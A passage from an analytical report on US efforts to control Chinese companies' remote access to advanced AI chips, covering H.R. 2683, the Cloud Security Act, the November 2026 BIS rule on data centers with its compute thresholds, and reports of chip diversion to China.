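Nobody spoke against the bill in either House debate, and the record of the 2026 debate does not explain why 22 members voted against it. The main arguments against the bill come from researchers who had studied cloud controls, from officials and companies defending chip sales to China, and from the bill's wording.

One objection to H.R. 2683 is that it is too broad. The bill covers any item subject to US jurisdiction and any foreign person, so BIS could in principle regulate a Canadian student's use of ordinary American software on a remote server. The text also does not distinguish clearly between renting a chip and using a chatbot that runs on one. In arguing against the chip-tracking bill, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, warned that even the impression of growing government control makes foreigners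 distrust American technology, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A power over every foreign user of the American cloud could cause the same distrust.

Supporters can point to the required finding of serious risk and the duty to inform Congress. These limits are modest because the secretary alone makes the finding and ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary court review. But ECRA already gives BIS very broad power over physical exports, and most physical exports need no license. The Senate bill shows that Congress could confine the power over remote access to the four adversary countries and still cover INF Tech and Tencent.

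Heim and Egan argue for keeping Chinese customers on American clouds, where the US government can monitor them and cut them off. That argument also counts against a ban. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a related argument for selling chips to China in July 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. On this view, a company that builds its software around Nvidia chips has less reason to help Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, improve its chips.

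But dependence gives Washington leverage only if it has the legal power to stop the service. It had little such power over Tencent's use of chips in Japan before the November 2026 rule. H.R. 2683 would provide that power, and BIS could use it to license rentals on condition that providers identify customers and report large training runs. Heim and Egan's argument is therefore a reason to oppose a blanket ban, and may even be a reason to support the bill. If BIS refused nearly all Chinese customers, however, as it long did for chip exports, the license requirement would amount to a ban and Washington would lose its leverage.

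Critics of a ban also expect Chinese customers to go elsewhere. CSET and CNAS warned in 2023 that controls on Americans' services would send business to foreign clouds. H.R. 2683 largely addresses that concern because its controls are tied to the chip and would apply equally to a French or Japanese provider using Nvidia hardware. A foreign cloud could avoid them only by using chips outside US jurisdiction or by ignoring US law.

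Chinese chipmakers are a more serious alternative. Losing access to rented Blackwells would give Chinese developers a reason to buy Huawei's chips and adapt their software to them, and that shift might be hard to reverse. But in November 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions. They would have had less need to hurry if they had a good substitute at home. A ban would probably reduce their computing power in the short run. The long-run effect depends on how quickly Chinese factories can produce better chips in quantity.

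The bill also fits awkwardly with the administration's sales policy. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. On January 13, 2026, the day after the House vote, BIS announced that it would review such applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, so it too has a TPP of about 15,800. BIS could therefore let a Chinese company own H200s in Shanghai while using its new power under the bill to stop the company from renting them in Virginia, even though Washington could switch off only the rented chips.

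The two policies need not conflict. BIS could allow the rental of any chip that it would license for sale and restrict only Blackwells, the chips in the INF Tech and Tencent cases, and their successors. Baumgartner's principle, that the government should be able to control remote access to whatever it can bar from export, leads to roughly that result. But H.R. 2683 doesn't require BIS to keep the two sets of rules consistent.

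The H200 policy has had little practical effect so far. The government granted licenses in May 2026, but Nvidia said they had attracted little interest, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter. Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed chips by December, according to Faisal. Weak demand for a chip that Chinese companies could legally buy is some evidence that export policy no longer decides what they use. It also fits a simpler explanation, that companies able to rent Blackwells abroad saw less reason to buy an older chip.

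### The Cloud Security Act

While the Remote Access Security Act was pending in the Senate, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, on June 26, 2026. It would allow cloud companies to tell the Commerce Department when they suspect foreign adversaries of misusing their services. Reporting would be voluntary (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

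Companies may want such permission because federal privacy law limits what a cloud provider can tell the government about its customers without a legal order. Gottheimer said the bill would give American companies "the legal clarity they need to do the right thing" (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

The approach is much less demanding than the mandatory checks and reports that Commerce proposed in 2024. It would cost companies little and could give Commerce information it now lacks. But providers risk losing revenue when they report a customer, and those that never check their customers will have little to report. Voluntary reports from American clouds would also have missed the chips in Jakarta and Osaka, which Indonesian and Japanese companies were renting out.

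## The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies

By the autumn of 2026, attention had moved from Jakarta and Osaka to Singapore, where the data center company Megaspeed is based. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US officials suspect the company of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

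Both are allegations. Sending the chips to China without a license would have broken rules in force since 2022, but renting them out from Singapore generally would not have, unless Megaspeed had a Chinese parent or knew of a prohibited military use.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The Information reported that those ties had enabled more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. The board reinstated him 11 days later, according to GadgetBond's *Jensen Huang returns as NVIDIA CEO after 11 days* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (2026) reports that Nvidia heard from senior US officials and then said it saw no danger to national security in bringing him back, but did not name the officials or disclose their advice. Congress also called Huang to a hearing.

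BIS released its rule on remote access between the resignation and the return, and the rule took effect on November 19. The affair may have sped up the rule, but the idea was not new. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described the department as finishing a rule that people had expected for some time.

### A license for the chip, not for the rental

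BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds an end-use control, § 744.24, to the EAR rather than calling renting an export. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips abroad if it knows that they will serve a data center that gives Chinese customers more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, the EAR's measure of chip performance. Here, "Chinese customers" means companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

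Suppose Blue Heron, the fictional start-up in Shenzhen, signs a contract to rent 10,000 H100s from a Malaysian company that hasn't bought them yet. The contract needs no license, but a supplier that knows about the contract needs one to ship the chips.

If the Malaysian company already has the chips and has been renting them to a local bank, switching that capacity to Blue Heron requires a license. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer even though the chips stay in the same racks. Whoever makes the transfer needs the license, whether that is the data center's owner, its operator or someone else. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to a company that took no part in the original sale.

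BIS's May 2025 warning about new uses of existing chips covered only military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, but under the November rule, Blue Heron's ordinary shopping assistant can also trigger the requirement.

In practice, the rule comes close to requiring a license for the rental itself, which may be why AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, says the rule treats remote access as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes, more carefully, that BIS has narrowed but not entirely overturned its old position that computing power is a service.

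BIS had good reason to take this indirect route. Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, so BIS's authority still rests on exports, reexports and transfers. A data center owner could therefore argue that a chip that stays in its rack, under the same owner's control, has not been transferred. BIS's own 2009 opinion would support that argument, and the bill would largely defeat it.

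The EAR often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that suppliers can't use that exemption to avoid this rule. A server that a Taiwanese company builds around covered American chips therefore remains subject to the rule.

BIS also expects data centers, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Foreign data centers must therefore do some of the customer checks that the dormant 2024 plan would have required of American cloud companies, but without that plan's detailed procedure.

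### How many chips reach the threshold

The threshold is easier to judge in chips. Dividing 12,000,000 by each chip's TPP, on Nvidia's published speeds, gives:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100, server version | 989 trillion | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| Blackwell B200 | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | about 330 |
| Blackwell in a 72-chip GB200 rack | 2,500 trillion | 40,000 | 300 |

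INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta are seven or eight times the threshold, and five of the 32 racks would have exceeded it. Datasection's 15,000 chips in Japan are 45 to 50 times the threshold, though Tencent had contracted for only part of that capacity. Shenzhen University's $28,000 Amazon account would have paid for far too few chips to reach the threshold.

The threshold is low for a rule about training leading models. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run that worried Heim and Egan. But BIS says it also wants to prevent Chinese companies from running advanced models, and a few hundred chips can run a trained model for a great many users.

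TPP also measures how fast the chips can run, not how much computing a customer does with them. On its face, the threshold therefore covers a company with access to 1,000 H100s for a weekend but not one that rents 700 for five years, even though the second could do far more computing.

### Which customers and data centers count

It is unclear whether a data center must count each Chinese customer's computing power separately or add it all together. BIS's explanation refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, which suggests a separate count, but elsewhere it refers to "companies", which suggests a combined one. The word "aggregate" doesn't resolve this, because it could mean adding up chips rather than customers.

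Whether a data center needs a license could depend on whether chips rented by different Chinese customers are counted together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s, no single customer comes near the threshold, but together they exceed it. A cautious operator would add up their chips until BIS settles the point. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of aggregation among the issues that industry should raise in its comments, due by January 19, 2027.

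The rule is clearer about splitting computing power among buildings. It adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A provider can't avoid the rule by putting 500 H100s in each of two buildings that it runs as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

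A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers. This would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. It would work better for running a finished model, since separate sites can serve separate users.

The restriction depends on whether the customer's home country is on the arms-embargo list. The data center can be in Japan, France or anywhere else abroad, and sales to data centers in China already required a license. Some reports also got the geography wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the restriction as applying to data centers in arms-embargoed nations.

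The new control appears not to cover data centers in the United States. BIS writes "wherever located" in one passage and "overseas data centers" in others, but the requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Installing a chip in Virginia and renting it to Blue Heron is none of these, and bringing the chip there from a factory in Taiwan is an import.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also points out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule therefore covers the two foreign cases that newspapers reported in 2025 but not ByteDance's earlier rental from Oracle in the United States.

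### Existing contracts and the recommender exemption

A data center that was already giving Chinese customers more than the threshold before November 19 has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if it wants to continue. Under the rule's wording, it must have the license by then, so applying isn't enough. Comments close four weeks before the deadline, so data centers will probably have to act before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

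A data center that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants. BIS could still pursue the second company for an unlicensed transfer if it takes on new work for Chinese companies.

BIS says it will review license applications case by case, so it could approve rentals under the kind of monitoring Heim and Egan wanted. But it also says the restrictions are meant to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. Licenses for large training clusters therefore look unlikely, though the rule does not forbid them.

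The legality of older rentals is disputed. Wiley says US export controls did not bar them. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions about past data center deployments for Chinese companies as "significant but contestable". If BIS maintains that some of those deployments already needed licenses, a data center that applies for one now may draw attention to its past conduct.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption should help companies like ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos.

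The exemption could be difficult to police, however, because the same Nvidia chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. A data center operator that relies on the exemption needs to know which of the two its customer is doing, but customers often have commercial reasons to keep their work private.

### Licenses for five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

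Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without this license if the supplier files the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. The exemption lifts only the country requirement, so an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia is still subject to § 744.24 if it rents more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

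Under these rules, Indosat's purchase of 32 racks for Jakarta would need a license even if Indosat had no Chinese customers, while Datasection's purchase for Japan would need one only because of Tencent. The country requirement therefore lets BIS review sales in Southeast Asia before the chips arrive, even if the supplier doesn't know who will rent them.

BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It said it could respond with import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower status for the country under US export controls, and penalties for the foreign companies involved. This gives governments a reason to police these rentals even if they previously had no duty to do so.

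Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips they make for other companies are controlled data center chips. The rule also leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise when the chip's designer comes from a country that faces a license requirement. This change targets companies that might have their own AI chips made in a third country instead of renting Nvidia's.

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal removes the export classification for AI model weights. If Blue Heron trains a model in Virginia, that classification no longer restricts it from sending the finished weights to Shenzhen. BIS kept the worldwide scope of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips, which lets it control chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

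### Who wrote the rule, and how people reacted

In an unusual step, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the work on it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication, The Next Web.

The announcement did not explain why the other agencies took over, though BIS's critics may see the change as a sign that the White House had lost patience with the bureau. BIS now has to interpret and enforce wording that others drafted, including the unclear passages about whose computing to count.

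Representative Moolenaar welcomed the rule, saying it closed a loophole that China had been exploiting. The rule does close it for large rentals in other countries, but not for rentals in the United States. Beijing has denounced American chip curbs in general as a threat to global supply chains.

On November 17, two days before the rule took effect, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, according to a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nanos and colleagues cite.

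Nanos and colleagues also relay reports that the server makers Dell and Supermicro told customers in those countries that they could not ship servers already ordered. Reportedly, data center companies with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can qualify for a grace period that, according to AIAIAI.FYI, lasts until December 21.

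By early December, SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reported. Some of the delayed projects may go ahead once BIS grants licenses. The rule's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Megaspeed affair, which gave banks and suppliers other reasons to avoid Chinese customers in the same few weeks. Still, shipments reportedly stopped to exactly the four Southeast Asian countries that BIS named, which suggests that the rule was a major cause of the delays and cancellations.

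The same researchers think physical smuggling is also a large problem. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. A rack of 72 Blackwells draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so if the chips were all Blackwells, there would be about 900,000 of them. That is some 50 times as many as in the INF Tech and Datasection clusters combined.

Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of that gap could be innocent, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no license. The prices are more suspicious, because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, as one would expect for AI servers.

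If the estimate is roughly right, the license requirement for the five countries may matter as much as the control on renting. Neither would stop what Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest leak, chips shipped from the United States to China through other countries. Those shipments are already illegal without a license, so stopping them depends on enforcement.

According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may respond to the rule by training their models at home and running them abroad. They would then need their scarce domestic chips for training, and could serve users from small foreign sites that stay below the threshold.
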